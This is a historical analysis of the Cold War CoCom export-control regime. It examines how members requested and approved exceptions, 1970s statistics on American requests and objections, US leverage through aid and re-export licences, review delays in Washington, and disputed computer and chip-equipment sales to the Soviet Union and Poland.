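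Conditions made agreement easier because they gave a doubtful government an alternative to accepting the original sale or blocking it. A slower processor limits what any user can do with the computer, including a weapons laboratory that acquires it later, whereas a restriction on use leaves its power unchanged and depends on the buyer's honesty and later checks. But the buyer may not want a slower machine, so the company could win approval in Paris and still lose the order. If the company reduced the computer's performance enough, the computer would qualify for an administrative exception and France would not need the committee's approval.

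Governments sometimes asked for assurances without making them a condition of approval. CoCom's *Record of Discussion on Netherlands Proposal to Export Electronic Valves to Poland* (1959) describes one such case from July of that year. The United States did not object to the sale, but it asked the Dutch government to seek assurances that the valves would not be used in radar equipment on ships that Poland was to export to the Soviet Union. The Dutch delegate replied that the original request had already dealt with this, but passed the message on anyway. The chairman then noted that nobody objected.

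### Détente, Afghanistan and China

In the 1950s exceptions also helped the United States avoid punishing its allies. The US Battle Act of 1951 threatened the allies' aid, but it let the president continue that aid where cutting it off would clearly harm American security. *Multilateral Export Control Policy* explains that when CoCom approved an exception for an ally's sale, the president had grounds to keep sending aid.

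Exceptions later became an important channel for trade. Their value rose from $11 million in 1967 to $62 million in 1970 and $214 million in 1977, as the two blocs traded more during détente, the easing of tensions between them. American prices nearly doubled over the decade, so the increase after inflation was roughly tenfold.

The members can hardly have applied the serious-damage test to these later sales. In 1977 they approved nearly 900 exceptions, worth on average about $250,000 each, and no government could have believed that refusing each one would endanger its country's well-being. By then American officials judged requests mainly by the goods' technical specifications, the proposed user and use, and whether the buyer could get something similar outside CoCom. These criteria concern what the buyer would gain, while the 1959 test also required the exporting country to be at risk of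 serious harm. The members seem to have moved towards approving sales that looked safe enough, which in 1959 had been the standard for small shipments.

After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, the United States persuaded the other members to allow no exceptions for sales to the Soviet Union of items under CoCom's general embargo, according to the National Academies. The list itself stayed the same, but a government could no longer seek an exception for, say, a Soviet hospital that wanted a computer slightly above the permitted limit. The policy probably made list reviews harder as well, because a government could no longer accept a strict limit in the hope of getting exceptions for its best Soviet customers.

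At a high-level meeting in February 1985, CoCom's members approved faster processing of exception requests for exports to China, which could already buy more advanced technology than the Soviet Union could. Requests could still be refused, but the change helped with a long-standing complaint about slow decisions. An exporter could lose a customer while waiting, even if CoCom eventually agreed to the sale.

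The American case for such sales was partly strategic. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Technology Transfer to China* (1987) explained that selling technology to China could strengthen it against the Soviet Union, build closer ties with the United States and earn American firms money. It also reported the opposing view that China was a potential adversary with an unpredictable political system. The United States tried to accommodate both views by encouraging trade while staying cautious about the most sensitive technology. Case-by-case exceptions suited this policy because CoCom could approve a computer for a Chinese factory without making the same model available to the Soviet Union.

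### The problems found in 1987

The National Academies panel thought the main problem with exceptions was that governments interpreted the rules differently. One government might think it could license a computer itself, while another thought the same machine needed full CoCom approval. They also disagreed about which conditions made a sale acceptable. Those disagreements at least came up in Paris, but a government that thought it could license a computer itself would not submit a request, so the others might not learn of the sale until afterwards. The British and Dutch statements about the E88CC show that members could compare interpretations, but only after somebody raised the question.

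To judge a request, officials had to understand technical and commercial information about the product and its buyer. The larger governments employed enough experts to do this, but smaller ones often consulted advisers from industry. Officials removed confidential details from the applications before showing them to these advisers, but suspicion remained that some governments were giving their own producers useful information about a competitor's business.

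The panel discussed a proposal to strengthen CoCom's technical staff so that smaller countries could take part in the assessments without relying on industry. Some people also wanted defence ministries to have a larger role. The members had already created a group of military experts, which met separately from CoCom and advised governments on how particular Western technologies might help the Soviet military. These experts had no commercial interest in the outcome, which answered the objection to relying on industry, but they could not be expected to give much weight to the cost of lost orders.

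Members also had trouble finding out what they had decided before. The panel proposed a "precedents file" containing past decisions on exceptions, descriptions of the goods and information about the end users. In 1987 these records were not on a computer and members could not readily consult them.

Such a file would have been most useful for routine requests, which seem to have been common. In a trial in the late 1970s, the American delegation in Paris recommended answers before the agencies in Washington had reached their own position. GAO reported that the delegation's recommendation matched Washington's position in 25 of 27 cases. American agencies were also considering whether to let the delegate approve requests with clear precedents, but they had not settled what counted as one.

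However, precedents can give a government more reason to object to a sale. It may accept one sale to a steelworks because this does not commit it to the next, but it has to be more careful if other members can cite that approval in every later negotiation. The panel proposed the file as a source of information and did not suggest that past decisions should bind anyone. That limit would have reduced the problem but not removed it.

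Exporters knew even less about past decisions than governments did. The panel suggested that members release information on approved and refused cases after perhaps six months, leaving out anything a competitor could use. Companies could then have judged an application's chances before spending months on it and promising a customer a machine they might never be allowed to deliver.

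## Who asked for exceptions and who refused them

Writers on CoCom often say that the United States filed most exception requests while blocking those of its allies. In 1979, *Multilateral Export Control Policy* already called it "ironic" that the member with the strictest reputation had become the main source of requests.

The best surviving figures cover 1974 to 1977, when the United States filed more exception requests than any other member but fewer than half of the total. Nearly all the requests that failed came from its allies. In 1977, the only year with a count of objections, the United States objected to 30 of the 31 requests that members refused.

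### Requests and approvals in the 1970s

CoCom published no statistics, so the figures come from outside compilations that the 1979 study reprinted. The scholars Richard Cupitt and John McIntyre worked out what happened to each year's requests, and the table uses their numbers. William Root, then at the State Department, gave a House subcommittee a separate count of approved exceptions.

| Year | All requests | American requests | American share | All approvals | American approvals |
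|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1,380 | 567 | 41% | 1,243 | not given |
| 1975 | 1,798 | 798 | 44% | 1,646 | not given |
| 1976 | 1,057 | 457 | 43% | 884 | 432 |
| 1977 | 1,087 | 419 | 39% | 836 | 358 |

Each year's total includes requests still pending at year's end, and some of these probably appear again in the next year's total. This makes little difference to the shares. Excluding requests left over from 1976 would raise the American share for 1977 from 39% to 41%.

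The United States had a larger share of approvals than of requests because its requests succeeded more often. By the end of 1976, the members had approved 95% of that year's American requests and 75% of everyone else's. According to Root's figures, the United States received 2,178 of the 4,423 exceptions approved from 1971 to 1975, or 49%. These figures cover only approved requests, but the 1979 study cites them as evidence that the United States made about half of all requests.

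Judging by the two sets of figures together, the United States probably did receive most of the exceptions approved from 1971 to 1973. The members approved 2,889 exceptions in 1974 and 1975, which leaves 1,534 for the three years before. The United States made only 1,365 requests in those two later years, so at least 813 of its 2,178 approvals must date from 1971 to 1973, or 53% of the total for that period.

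This calculation assumes that Root counted approvals the same way as Cupitt and McIntyre. Their figures agree for 1976 but not for 1977, when Root lists 886 approvals and Cupitt and McIntyre list 836. The lower number is probably right, because it fits the total of 1,087 requests. It puts the American share of approvals that year at 43%, compared with 40% using Root's figure. In 1978, according to Root, the share was back up to 48%.

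The American share of approved exceptions was smaller when measured by value. American exceptions made up $71 million of the $162 million that members approved in 1976 (44%), and $55 million of the $214 million approved in 1977 (26%).

### China and the 1980s

The National Academies panel wrote in 1987 that the United States had "consistently submitted a majority" of the requests for exceptions, at first for sales to the Soviet Union and later to China. This is wrong for 1974 to 1977, but it may well be right for the mid-1980s.

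The only percentage for that period comes from the Los Angeles Times' *Red Tape Snarls High-Tech Trade*, which reported in March 1985, without giving a source, that the United States made 70% of all applications to CoCom. It also reported that 877 American cases were pending in February 1985, 807 of them for China. The United States had not filed that many requests for all countries combined in any year from 1974 to 1977.

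China had not always been so important. Gong found in CoCom's records that France asked to export computers to China only five times in 1976, for a total of about $1.2 million, and Britain only once. After President Reagan relaxed American policy in 1983, US firms applied for many more licences to sell there. The Office of Technology Assessment counted 4,300 applications for China in 1983 and 10,200 in 1985. Most never went to CoCom, since only 13% to 17% of the China cases that the United States closed in 1986 had gone through it. Even so, the United States sent CoCom 237 China cases in January 1986 alone, more than half as many as it had sent for all countries in the whole of 1977.

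At that rate, the United States could easily have made most of the requests. The other members together made about 670 in 1977, a number the United States would have passed in three months. But the allies were also selling more to China, and no count of their requests in the 1980s seems to have been published. GAO found in 1990 that the American government gave businesses no information about the exceptions CoCom had granted, mainly because of concerns about confidentiality.

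The numbers fell after the members agreed in late 1985 that each government could license more exports to China by itself. By August 1986 the United States was sending CoCom only 64 China cases a month. A similar change may explain why total requests fell from 1,798 in 1975 to 1,057 in 1976, just after a list review had set new standards for computers. American requests fell by 43% and the other members' requests by 40%, so the American share hardly changed. In both periods the number of requests probably depended as much on where the members had set the technical limits as on how much their firms wanted to sell.

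### Why there were so many American requests

The usual explanation is that the United States led in computers, which made up a growing share of the exceptions. The 1979 study reports that the members approved computer sales worth $21 million in 1971 and $168 million in 1977, and that computers rose from 23% to 63% of the value of all approved exceptions over the same period. These figures leave out four unusually large cases from 1973 to 1975, none of which led to an export.

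The percentages are approximate. For 1974 the study gives $120 million for approved computers but $119 million for approved exceptions of every kind, so the two series cannot cover exactly the same sales. With either total, computers made up more than half of the value from 1974 onwards.

A country with a technical lead requests more exceptions because a firm needs one only when its product is above the limit. If the limit for computers is 20 units and a French company's machine runs at 18, France can license the sale without asking anyone. An American company whose machine runs at 30 needs an exception to sell to the same customer. In a March 1972 document that Gong quotes, the State Department said that the embargo covered the more sophisticated American avionics, communications equipment and computers but not those of less advanced producers.

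The values of the exceptions fit this explanation less well. In 1977 the average approved American exception was worth about $154,000, compared with about $332,000 for the other members. If the United States was mainly asking to sell the most advanced computers, its requests would probably have been the more expensive ones.

Part of the answer may be that requests did not always come from the home government of the company that had developed the product. The Cyber 172, which France asked to sell to China in the mid-1970s, came from the French subsidiary of Control Data, an American company. The contract was worth $6.7 million, about forty times the average American exception, but it counted as a French request.

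In July 1978 the United States and Japan disagreed about which of them should ask CoCom to approve an IBM 370/138 computer for a factory in the Chinese city of Shenyang. The United States had submitted the request, but the Japanese delegate objected that IBM Japan had assembled the machine, mostly from parts made outside the United States, and that Japan should apply instead. West Germany, which had been in similar disputes over IBM's German subsidiary, took Japan's side. The United States withdrew its request in September, Japan submitted its own, and the members approved it. This single sale would probably appear in the statistics as both an American withdrawal and a Japanese approval.

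American firms may also have asked for permission more readily. The National Academies panel thought that when it was unclear whether a product was controlled, American companies tended to turn down the order or apply for approval, while foreign companies were more likely to accept it and ship. If so, the figures overstate the American share, because some of the other countries' sales should have gone through CoCom but didn't.

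Most of the evidence for this comes from American companies' allegations about their competitors, which the 1979 study described as usually circumstantial or anecdotal. The Office of Technology Assessment heard the same complaints in the 1980s but could not find specific examples involving China. The panel's explanation is plausible because some governments put much less effort into enforcement than others, but nobody has shown how many requests it accounts for.

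By the 1980s, some American companies were also applying for licences for sales they might never make. Several firms might each apply for a licence, hoping to win the same Chinese order. Others applied repeatedly because a past approval could help with a later application and there was no penalty for doing so. In 1985 the US government approved licences for China worth $5.5 billion, but total American exports to China that year, including goods that needed no such licence, were only $3.9 billion. A few large companies filed many of these applications. One of them had filed more than 15% of the China applications that had been pending for over 60 days.

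These figures cover American licences, only some of which went to CoCom, and are of little use for the 1970s. But they suggest that a 70% share of applications in 1985, if the newspaper was right, was not necessarily 70% of the sales.

### Whose requests the members refused

The members refused 12 requests in 1974, 22 in 1975, 36 in 1976 and 31 in 1977. The table lists none of these 101 refusals as American. The other members had about 3,100 requests in the same four years, so roughly 3% of theirs were refused. At that rate, more than 70 American requests would have been refused.

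Refusals of the allies' requests became more common, rising from 1.5% in 1974 to 6% in 1976 before falling to a little under 5% in 1977. But even in 1976, the members approved 452 of the allies' 600 requests before the end of the year. Saying that the United States blocked its allies' requests is therefore misleading if it suggests that most of them failed.

The 1977 figures may omit one refusal of an American request. The American requests listed as approved, withdrawn or pending add up to 418, but the total is given as 419. The table also lists no American requests as refused, yet it values refused American requests at $30,000. A single small refusal would explain both discrepancies. It might also be the one refusal to which the United States did not object, since it would hardly have objected to its own request. However, the table gives the same $30,000 as the value of five American requests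 withdrawn that year, so the value for refusals may be a copying mistake.

CoCom almost never refused American requests because the US government, which raised almost all of the objections, had approved them before they reached Paris. The same departments in Washington reviewed American companies' applications and the allies' requests, using the same criteria. The other governments also decided which applications to forward, but those requests still needed US approval afterwards.

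American companies could therefore lose a sale without adding to CoCom's refusals. In September 1975, for instance, a board of senior officials from several US departments rejected an application by the American firm Burroughs to sell China a B-7700 computer. If the French government had supported a similar sale and the United States had objected in Paris, CoCom would have recorded a refusal. CoCom's figures leave out American applications that failed before they reached Paris, so they are not enough to compare how Washington treated its own companies with how it treated those of its allies.

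Washington could sometimes stop an application without refusing it. In January 1985 the Commerce Department formally denied only 0.12% of the China applications it closed, but it returned 29% to the exporter without a decision. The department could return an application when it needed more information, and critics suspected that some returns were really refusals. By December 1986 the department was returning 9% and denying 1.2%.

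This screening explains why American requests succeeded in Paris. It cannot explain why there were so many, because strict reviews at home, if anything, kept the number down. The American lead in computers and the habits of American exporters must have been strong enough to make the United States the largest applicant anyway.

In 1977 the United States objected to 30 of the 31 refused requests, so the fourteen other members stopped only one sale that the United States was willing to accept. Other governments may also have objected to some of those 30 requests, so the figures do not show how many of the sales would have gone through if the United States had agreed to them.

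### What the refusals leave out

Refusals do not capture all blocking, because a government that expected an objection could withdraw its request first. Counting withdrawals makes a large difference in 1976. In this table, the figures for the other members are the totals minus the American figures.

| Outcome in 1976 | American requests | Value | Other members' requests | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
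| Approved | 432 | $71 million | 452 | $91 million |
| Refused | 0 | $0 | 36 | $24 million |
| Withdrawn | 7 | $1 million | 29 | $186 million |
| Still pending | 18 | $7 million | 83 | $66 million |
| Total | 457 | $79 million | 600 | $367 million |

Including the seven American requests, governments withdrew requests worth $187 million that year, and the members approved requests worth $162 million. For the allies alone, the withdrawn requests were worth twice as much as the approved ones. Refusals stopped about 7% of the allies' requests by value, while refusals and withdrawals together stopped 57%.

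Most of this money was probably in a few large contracts. The allies' withdrawn requests were worth $6.4 million each on average, compared with about $200,000 for those that succeeded. One or two very large sales could have produced the whole difference. In 1977 the allies withdrew more requests, 39 instead of 29, but these were worth only about $9 million. The 1976 figure therefore does not mean that CoCom usually stopped half of the trade its members proposed.

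Not every withdrawal was a hidden veto. In the IBM case, one government withdrew a request that another then took over successfully. The table does not give the reasons for withdrawals, but some governments probably withdrew because the United States objected, and it was most likely to object to large contracts for advanced equipment. The requests formally refused in 1976 were also large, averaging about $670,000, more than three times the average for approved requests from allies.

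Approved requests may also have met objections. The United States opposed the French sale of the Cyber 172, and the members agreed to it only after Control Data accepted safeguards on how the Chinese would use the machine. A table of outcomes would record this only as an approved French request. Requests still pending at the end of a year are just as hard to interpret. At the end of 1977, 121 requests from the other members and 55 from the United States were pending, and some of the allies' sales may have been waiting for an American answer.

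No single figure can show how much allied trade the United States stopped. Counting only refusals gives too low a figure because it omits sales that governments gave up on. Adding every withdrawn request would probably make the figure too high, especially for 1976.

### A British estimate of American objections

The best-known figure for American objections in the 1980s comes from Barry Caine, a British businessman who was general manager for Eastern Europe at the computer company ICL. He told the House of Commons trade and industry committee that he thought most objections came from the United States, "I would say 90% of the time". The Los Angeles Times article *Support Fades for East Bloc High-Tech Ban* quoted the remark in November 1989, but Caine may have made it earlier, since the committee had published its report on trade with Eastern Europe in 1988.

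Caine was in a good position to know which of ICL's sales had failed. But companies did not take part in CoCom's meetings, so Caine must have learned who had objected from officials or others in the trade. Caine also sold computers to Eastern Europe, a business in which American objections were probably more common than in most others. Someone selling machine tools, or selling computers to China, might have given quite a different estimate. The phrase "I would say" also suggests that Caine was giving a rough impression, not a count.

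The estimate of 90% is more convincing because it is close to the figure for 1977, when the United States objected to 30 of 31 refused requests, or 97%. The 1977 figure comes from a table that two scholars and a government study had published ten years before the estimate, and the estimate comes from a businessman's experience, so the two are very unlikely to have the same errors. Together they make it likely that the United States was still the main objector in the late 1980s, but not that its share had fallen from 97% to 90%.

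Caine's estimate of 90% also doesn't show how often requests failed. The newspaper reported that CoCom was by then considering thousands of requests a year. If the members refused 3% of 3,000 requests and the United States objected to 90% of those, American objections would have affected about 80 sales. If the members refused 10%, the objections would have affected 270.

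## How the United States shaped decisions beyond its vote

Any member of CoCom could object to a sale, but only the United States could also cut off another member's aid or forbid a foreign company to resell American parts. It had a much larger export control bureaucracy than the other members and took much longer to answer their requests, and these delays affected their exporters. Some of this influence was deliberate policy, but the delays seem to have come mostly from the way Washington organised its reviews.

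### Aid and the Battle Act

The U.S. Congress passed the Battle Act, formally the Mutual Defense Assistance Control Act, in October 1951. It required the government to draw up a list of strategic goods and to end all military, economic and financial aid to any country that knowingly let them go to the Soviet bloc. The act allowed no exceptions for arms and atomic energy materials. For other listed goods, such as petroleum and machines for making weapons, the president could waive the penalty on security grounds. He had to consider the ally's contribution to the common defence, the importance of the aid, the ally's need for imports from the Soviet bloc and the quality of its export controls. He also had to explain the decision to six congressional committees.

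That December the United States sent the embargo list to the 61 countries receiving its aid. According to GAO, the list followed CoCom's. The act thus added an American penalty to the CoCom agreement, which had no penalty of its own.

Allies soon shipped listed goods despite the embargo, mostly under contracts they had signed before it took effect in January 1952. Eastern European countries had often already delivered timber, grain or coal and were waiting for machinery in return. President Truman continued aid to the Netherlands after it let oil-drilling equipment go to Poland, to Italy after it sent a grinding machine to Romania, and to Denmark after it delivered a tanker to the Soviet Union. In a letter to Congress published by the Truman Library (1952), he also continued aid to Britain, France and Italy, which had shipped goods worth $2.5 million, including forging machines, aluminium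 and ball bearings.

Truman argued that ending the aid would endanger a $25 billion investment in Western defence over $2.5 million of goods that had already been shipped. It would also have encouraged more such trade, because American aid helped Western Europe manage with less Eastern coal and grain. Without the aid, these countries would have had to sell more to the Soviet bloc to pay for those imports.

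The threat had some effect. At Washington's request, Western European governments froze their remaining shipments under old contracts while they reviewed them with the Americans, and they cancelled about a quarter of the shipments. But President Eisenhower chose not to punish anyone. TIME reported that he continued aid to Denmark, France, Italy, Norway and Britain after they had shipped about $6 million of strategic goods.

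CoCom's exceptions also helped presidents avoid a confrontation, since a president could cite an approved exception as grounds for continuing an ally's aid. But in his letter Truman relied on the old contracts and did not mention CoCom approval, so exceptions were probably only one of the justifications presidents used.

*Multilateral Export Control Policy* says that the absence of penalties reflected American decisions and does not prove that the allies complied. It also says that publicity may have deterred some sales, because the State Department's annual reports to Congress listed the countries, products and values involved.

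### Why the threat lost its force

In the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Report and Recommendation on Measures Short of Terminating Aid* (1952), a working group concluded that the United States could hardly end aid to a major ally without damaging that ally's contribution to the common defence. The group suggested gentler pressure, including delaying tactics and control over export licences and defence contracts, though it preferred to use such measures as rewards.

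The Defense Department had already withheld contracts from some foreign firms because they dealt with the Soviet bloc. The group doubted that such measures had achieved much, partly because the country concerned did not always know why it was losing business. A draft staff study from May 1955, filed with the Office of the Secretary of Defense memorandum, described offering companies another market as the best way to induce them not to sell to the bloc. One option was to buy their goods for American stockpiles.

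Meanwhile, American aid was falling. The table's figures come from *Multilateral Export Control Policy* and are in billions of dollars. Trade includes both exports and imports.

| Year | Economic aid to Western Europe | Military aid | Western Europe's trade with Eastern Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1949 | 6.3 | none listed | 1.8 |
| 1951 | 2.3 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| 1953 | 1.3 | 2.9 | 1.7 |
| 1955 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

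Aid was more than three times as large as this trade in 1949 but smaller than it by 1955. The point at which trade overtook aid has no special meaning, because a dollar of aid was usually worth more to a government than a dollar of trade, for which it had to give up goods or money. Most of the trade was also in goods that nobody had embargoed.

In 1952 and 1953, countries receiving aid knowingly let through only about $15 million of embargoed goods, while the United States gave Western Europe about $6.5 billion. No government would have made such small sales if it had expected to lose its share of that aid. The threat to cut off aid was therefore weak even when aid was plentiful, because carrying it out would have hurt the United States too. The shift from economic to military aid probably made the threat even weaker, since cutting off military aid would have directly harmed NATO.

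GAO illustrated the later decline by comparing the $16.8 billion that Western Europe, Japan and Canada received in the Marshall Plan years with their $19.6 billion of trade in manufactured goods with communist countries in 1976. The comparison exaggerates the change because it sets several years of aid against one year of trade at much higher prices. Still, by the 1970s the United States had little aid left that it could threaten to withdraw, and its allies had much more trade to protect.

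### Control of American parts

A French company that wanted to sell Poland equipment with American parts might need a re-export licence from the United States as well as CoCom's approval. American officials reviewed its application as they would an American exporter's. No other CoCom member required such licences.

For goods with American parts, US re-export licensing could be more powerful than a veto. The French government could override an objection in CoCom by declaring a national-interest exception, but the exporting company would still need an American licence. If it shipped the goods without one, the United States could add it to a list of firms and people denied American exports. The American control list was also longer than CoCom's, and West German officials complained that Washington could refuse re-export licences for political reasons that made little sense abroad.

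More than a quarter of the other members' exception requests in 1977 involved goods that needed an American licence. Staats (1979) told a Senate committee in *Administration of Export Controls* that the US government reviewed these sales twice, once for the re-export licence and again for CoCom. At least three member governments responded by requiring their companies to obtain the American licence before applying for a national licence or CoCom approval. In those countries, the US government could stop a sale before the exporter's own government had considered it.

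The US government considered giving up its control over re-exports in 1973, but decided that many other members' national controls were less effective than its own. After a CoCom meeting in October 1977, the State Department again suggested relaxing the control, but the other agencies did not agree. One remaining option was to let CoCom's review of a request also serve as the US re-export review. GAO supported this because American officials could still examine the sale in a single review.

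The National Academies panel found only one plausible reason for the United States to apply re-export controls to goods that CoCom already controlled: it did not trust the other members to prevent diversion. The panel doubted that the controls helped, because if a government could not stop a questionable sale by a company on its own territory, officials in Washington were unlikely to do better from a distance. The other members also made equally advanced products with no American parts.

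The controls gave foreign companies a reason to avoid American parts, and GAO found in 1979 that some were looking for substitutes or developing them. By 1986 this seems to have been common. In the National Academies' *Panel Foreign Fact-Finding Mission Reports*, many European companies said they were trying to design products without American components. Most were reluctant to leave suppliers they had used for years, but once they had switched, for example to a Japanese supplier, American firms found it very hard to win them back. The controls therefore weakened American influence as well as reducing American sales.

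Europeans were still complaining about the American controls in 1990, when British industrialists called them "damned interference" with trade, according to the National Academies' *Panel Foreign Fact-Finding Mission Reports* (1991). The industrialists said many firms had avoided working with American companies for fear that American policy would change.

### The larger American staff

The size of the American bureaucracy mattered most in list reviews. The National Academies panel suggested that its size might explain why the United States made more proposals than any other member. Members discussed only the categories for which there was a proposal, so a government with enough experts to draft many proposals had more control over the agenda.

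For the 1978 review, the United States set up eleven technical groups. Each was to examine twelve questions about every category it covered, such as who made the product, how civilians and armed forces used it, and whether a buyer could learn to manufacture it by taking it apart. Six committees of industry and government experts also gave advice. A smaller member could veto the resulting proposals, but it would have found it harder to write a better technical definition of its own.

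Europeans complained in 1986 that the United States put items on CoCom's agenda with little or no notice and then demanded immediate action. This made it harder for governments with fewer experts to prepare a reply. But the United States' large staff could also weaken its position. In the review before 1978, Defense Department representatives made major changes to some proposals at the last minute, and the United States drew strong criticism for failing to present a united position.

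### Delay and the 1979 audit

The United States rarely recommended refusing a request, Staats told the senators, but it often took a long time to approve one.

The other members submitted 202 requests in the first half of 1977. The United States decided 41 by the first date for discussion and another 31 within the two-week extension. It missed both deadlines for the other 130, or 64%. These figures came from American officials at CoCom, who were worried about the delays.

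GAO then examined 76 requests that the members resolved in the second half of 1977. For 28 of these, the exporter also needed an American re-export licence. Those requests took 188.7 days on average, compared with 57.1 days for the other 48.

These averages are a misleading guide to ordinary requests because of how GAO chose its sample. It included all 12 refusals, all 16 withdrawals and all 6 approved requests that dated from before 1977, but only 42, or one in five, of the requests that members both submitted and approved in 1977. Refused, withdrawn and older requests thus made up 45% of the sample but only about 14% of the requests it represented.

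| Type of request | Number needing a US licence | Average days | Number not needing one | Average days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused, withdrawn or submitted before 1977 | 17 | 286.9 | 17 | 108.6 |
| Submitted and approved in 1977 | 11 | 36.7 | 31 | 28.8 |
| Whole sample | 28 | 188.7 | 48 | 57.1 |

For requests submitted and approved in 1977, average times with and without a re-export licence differed by only eight days. Counting each of these requests five times, to make up for the ones GAO left out, gives overall averages of about 96 days with a licence and 37 without. Nearly all of this still large gap comes from the difficult cases.

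Even there, the licence requirement may not explain the whole difference. Equipment with American parts may have been more advanced on average, in which case officials would have examined it more closely anyway. The corrected figures also suggest that about 24% of requests needing an American licence fell into the difficult group, compared with 10% of the others. The goods may have been more sensitive, the licence requirement may have caused the difficulty, or both.

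GAO also examined 48 requests that did not need a re-export licence. The United States reserved its opinion on at least 25 of them, and other members on only 5. In the 45 cases with adequate records, the American reserve lasted 36.1 days on average, while the longest reserve by any other member averaged 0.9 days. Difficult cases again raised the American average, which was only 9 days for requests submitted and approved in 1977.

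Delay gave the United States some influence even when nobody intended it. An exporter who expected to wait months could offer a less capable machine that was easier to approve, or give up the order. GAO did not count how often this happened. The American delegation in Paris sometimes could not explain why a request was taking so long, so the other governments had nothing to tell their exporters.

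### The review in Washington

The State Department needed the other agencies' agreement, so a sale required unanimity in Washington as well as in CoCom, and one department's doubts could delay an answer to an ally.

The technical review was often the slowest part. The Defense Department's export control office sent a request to the armed services it thought should examine it. Each service prepared its own position, and the office combined these positions with intelligence and defence policy before replying to the State Department.

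The US Navy gave this work to a section of three people, who handled 151 commercial cases and 1,200 munitions cases in 1977. They could deal with a request themselves in about a week, but a laboratory review took from 20 days to more than 120. Most of the laboratories worked only for payment, and their managers had refused export control work because the section had no money to pay them. The Navy had asked for $2 million to solve this and hoped to cut reviews to 15 days or less.

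Two Air Force officers coordinated about 200 CoCom requests and 1,800 munitions requests a year. They rarely sent one outside the Pentagon, because replies took too long. Their reviews usually took two to five weeks, which they considered good. Yet CoCom expected a decision after 18 days, so an Air Force review alone could use up all of that time. Army laboratories had answered the Defense Department directly for so long that officials were unsure who the Army's central contact was.

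Some American export control officials did not know that CoCom had deadlines. GAO concluded that the review system was not designed to meet them. A Defense Department reorganisation announced in 1977 would have added steps, but the department could not fill the necessary posts and the old arrangement continued.

The State Department tried to speed up American decisions on CoCom requests after the October 1977 meeting, when the official in charge of the effort questioned whether CoCom could survive without better American performance. One idea was to let the Commerce Department decide some requests alone, but the agencies found only four product lines for which this was practical, and few CoCom requests involved them. A separate arrangement for computers, in which the Defense Department set technical limits within which the Commerce Department could decide alone, helped more. The State Department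 found that computer requests then moved faster.

### "The conscience of COCOM"

American officials explained some of the delay more favorably to the United States. They saw their country as "the conscience of COCOM", which had to insist on careful technical reviews and restrain allies too eager for trade. Some suspected that other members relied on Washington to do the difficult technical work, which let them approve requests quickly while the United States took the blame for holding them up.

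GAO found some support for the complaint that other governments contributed to the delays. In five cases that the United States had held for more than 90 days, American licensing officers said the original request had not contained enough information. The governments that had submitted these requests took between 85 and 266 days to supply what was missing, so no reviewer could have met an 18-day deadline.

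There is less evidence that the other members left the technical review to Washington. Their reserves were very short, as one would expect if they relied on the Americans to check the goods. But they might equally have trusted the requesting government, which had already reviewed the sale, or have been less worried about the technology. Most of their delegates could also decide on requests in Paris, which helped keep the reserves short.

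## Disputed sales of computers and chip-making equipment, 1968–1980

An ally that would not accept an American objection could appeal to Washington and, if the sale mattered enough, to the president. Britain did this over two computers for a Soviet laboratory. Britain and France did it over machinery for Poland to make integrated circuits, the chips that carry many transistors on a single piece of silicon. In both disputes the United States eventually withdrew its objection.

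These sales are unrepresentative of CoCom's work, because governments accepted nearly all refusals and would have appealed to a president only over orders they were not prepared to lose. The files are a good guide to how an ally could get an objection lifted, but they are not reliable evidence of how often allies succeeded.

### Two British computers for Serpukhov

In February 1970 the British computer company ICL had Soviet orders for four large machines but no licence to export any of them. Two were 1906A computers for the Institute of High Energy Physics at Serpukhov, near Moscow, and two were for the Soviet planning agency. These details come from a report in *The Times*, kept with other cuttings in the CIA's *Inquiry from Mr. George Murphy, Joint Congressional Committee on Atomic Energy* (1971). ICL's managing director, Arthur Humphreys, had just told a parliamentary subcommittee that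 Soviet customers often insisted on ordering equipment the embargo did not allow. This often left ICL unsure whether it had won an order.

The United States objected to the Serpukhov sale. Edward Heath, the British prime minister, discussed it with Nixon during a visit in December 1970, and Nixon promised a re-examination. In March 1971 Tam Dalyell, a member of Parliament, asked Heath whether Nixon had pressed Britain to insist on inspecting the computers on site, to make sure nobody used them for military work. Heath replied that discussions were continuing (Hansard, 1971).

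On 12 May Nixon wrote to Heath that an arrangement "should be possible". Officials spent another six weeks on the details, and the United States formally lifted its objection on 25 June. A week later, according to Hansard, Heath told Parliament that the computers were worth over £5 million and that the contract would include conditions to keep their use peaceful. He did not describe the conditions, so it is unclear whether they included the inspections Dalyell had asked about.

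In May Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, learned that Washington had already agreed to the sale, and arranged to see the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. "I at least wanted to get some political credit," Kissinger wrote in *Memorandum of Conversation*. Dobrynin said the computer would have "great symbolic significance". Britain had negotiated for months to get American consent, and Kissinger was now presenting that consent to the Soviet Union as a favour. Political credit was not the reason for the approval, but the episode meant that the United States could gain something in talks with a buyer by dropping its objection to an ally's sale.

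### French and British plans for Poland

CoCom's members had already argued about electronics for Poland in March 1960, when Britain and the United States objected to a French sale of crystal diodes, small components used in radio and television sets. According to COCOM's *Coordinating Committee Record of Discussion on Proposed French Export of Crystal Diodes* (1960), the British thought these diodes were generally better than those normally used in such sets. In 1971, however, Britain asked to help Poland mass-produce integrated circuits.

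France had earlier planned to help Poland make transistors. In August 1969 a French diplomat made the case for the plan to Helmut Sonnenfeldt of the National Security Council staff. *Information Memorandum From Helmut Sonnenfeldt of the National Security Council Staff* reports that the diplomat denied intending to bypass CoCom. The diplomat argued that Poland could get similar equipment elsewhere and would come to depend on the Soviet Union if the West lost the contract. The German company Siemens was about to send a team. When Sonnenfeldt pointed out that the Germans had to follow CoCom's rules too, the diplomat answered that they might be "more clever" in getting around them.

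Nixon agreed to the transistors that October. They were the first phase of a $100 million industrial deal, and in June 1970 France asked CoCom to approve the next phase, the manufacture of integrated circuits. The United States objected in October. France then invited American experts to a plant in Grenoble with two production lines, one that could make military-grade circuits and another that made a lower civilian grade. The French said that only the civilian line would be the model for the Polish factory.

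An American expert visited Grenoble, but US departments drew opposite conclusions from the expert's report, according to *French Proposal to Manufacture Integrated Circuits in Poland* (Davis and Kissinger, 1971). The State Department thought the sale unlikely to endanger American security and feared that refusing it would damage relations with France. The Defense Department expected the sale to help Poland and the Soviet Union produce large numbers of good, cheap circuits for military use, and the CIA agreed. The Commerce Department also saw a major security risk, and added that the United States could not defend approving such foreign sales while keeping American producers out of the same market.

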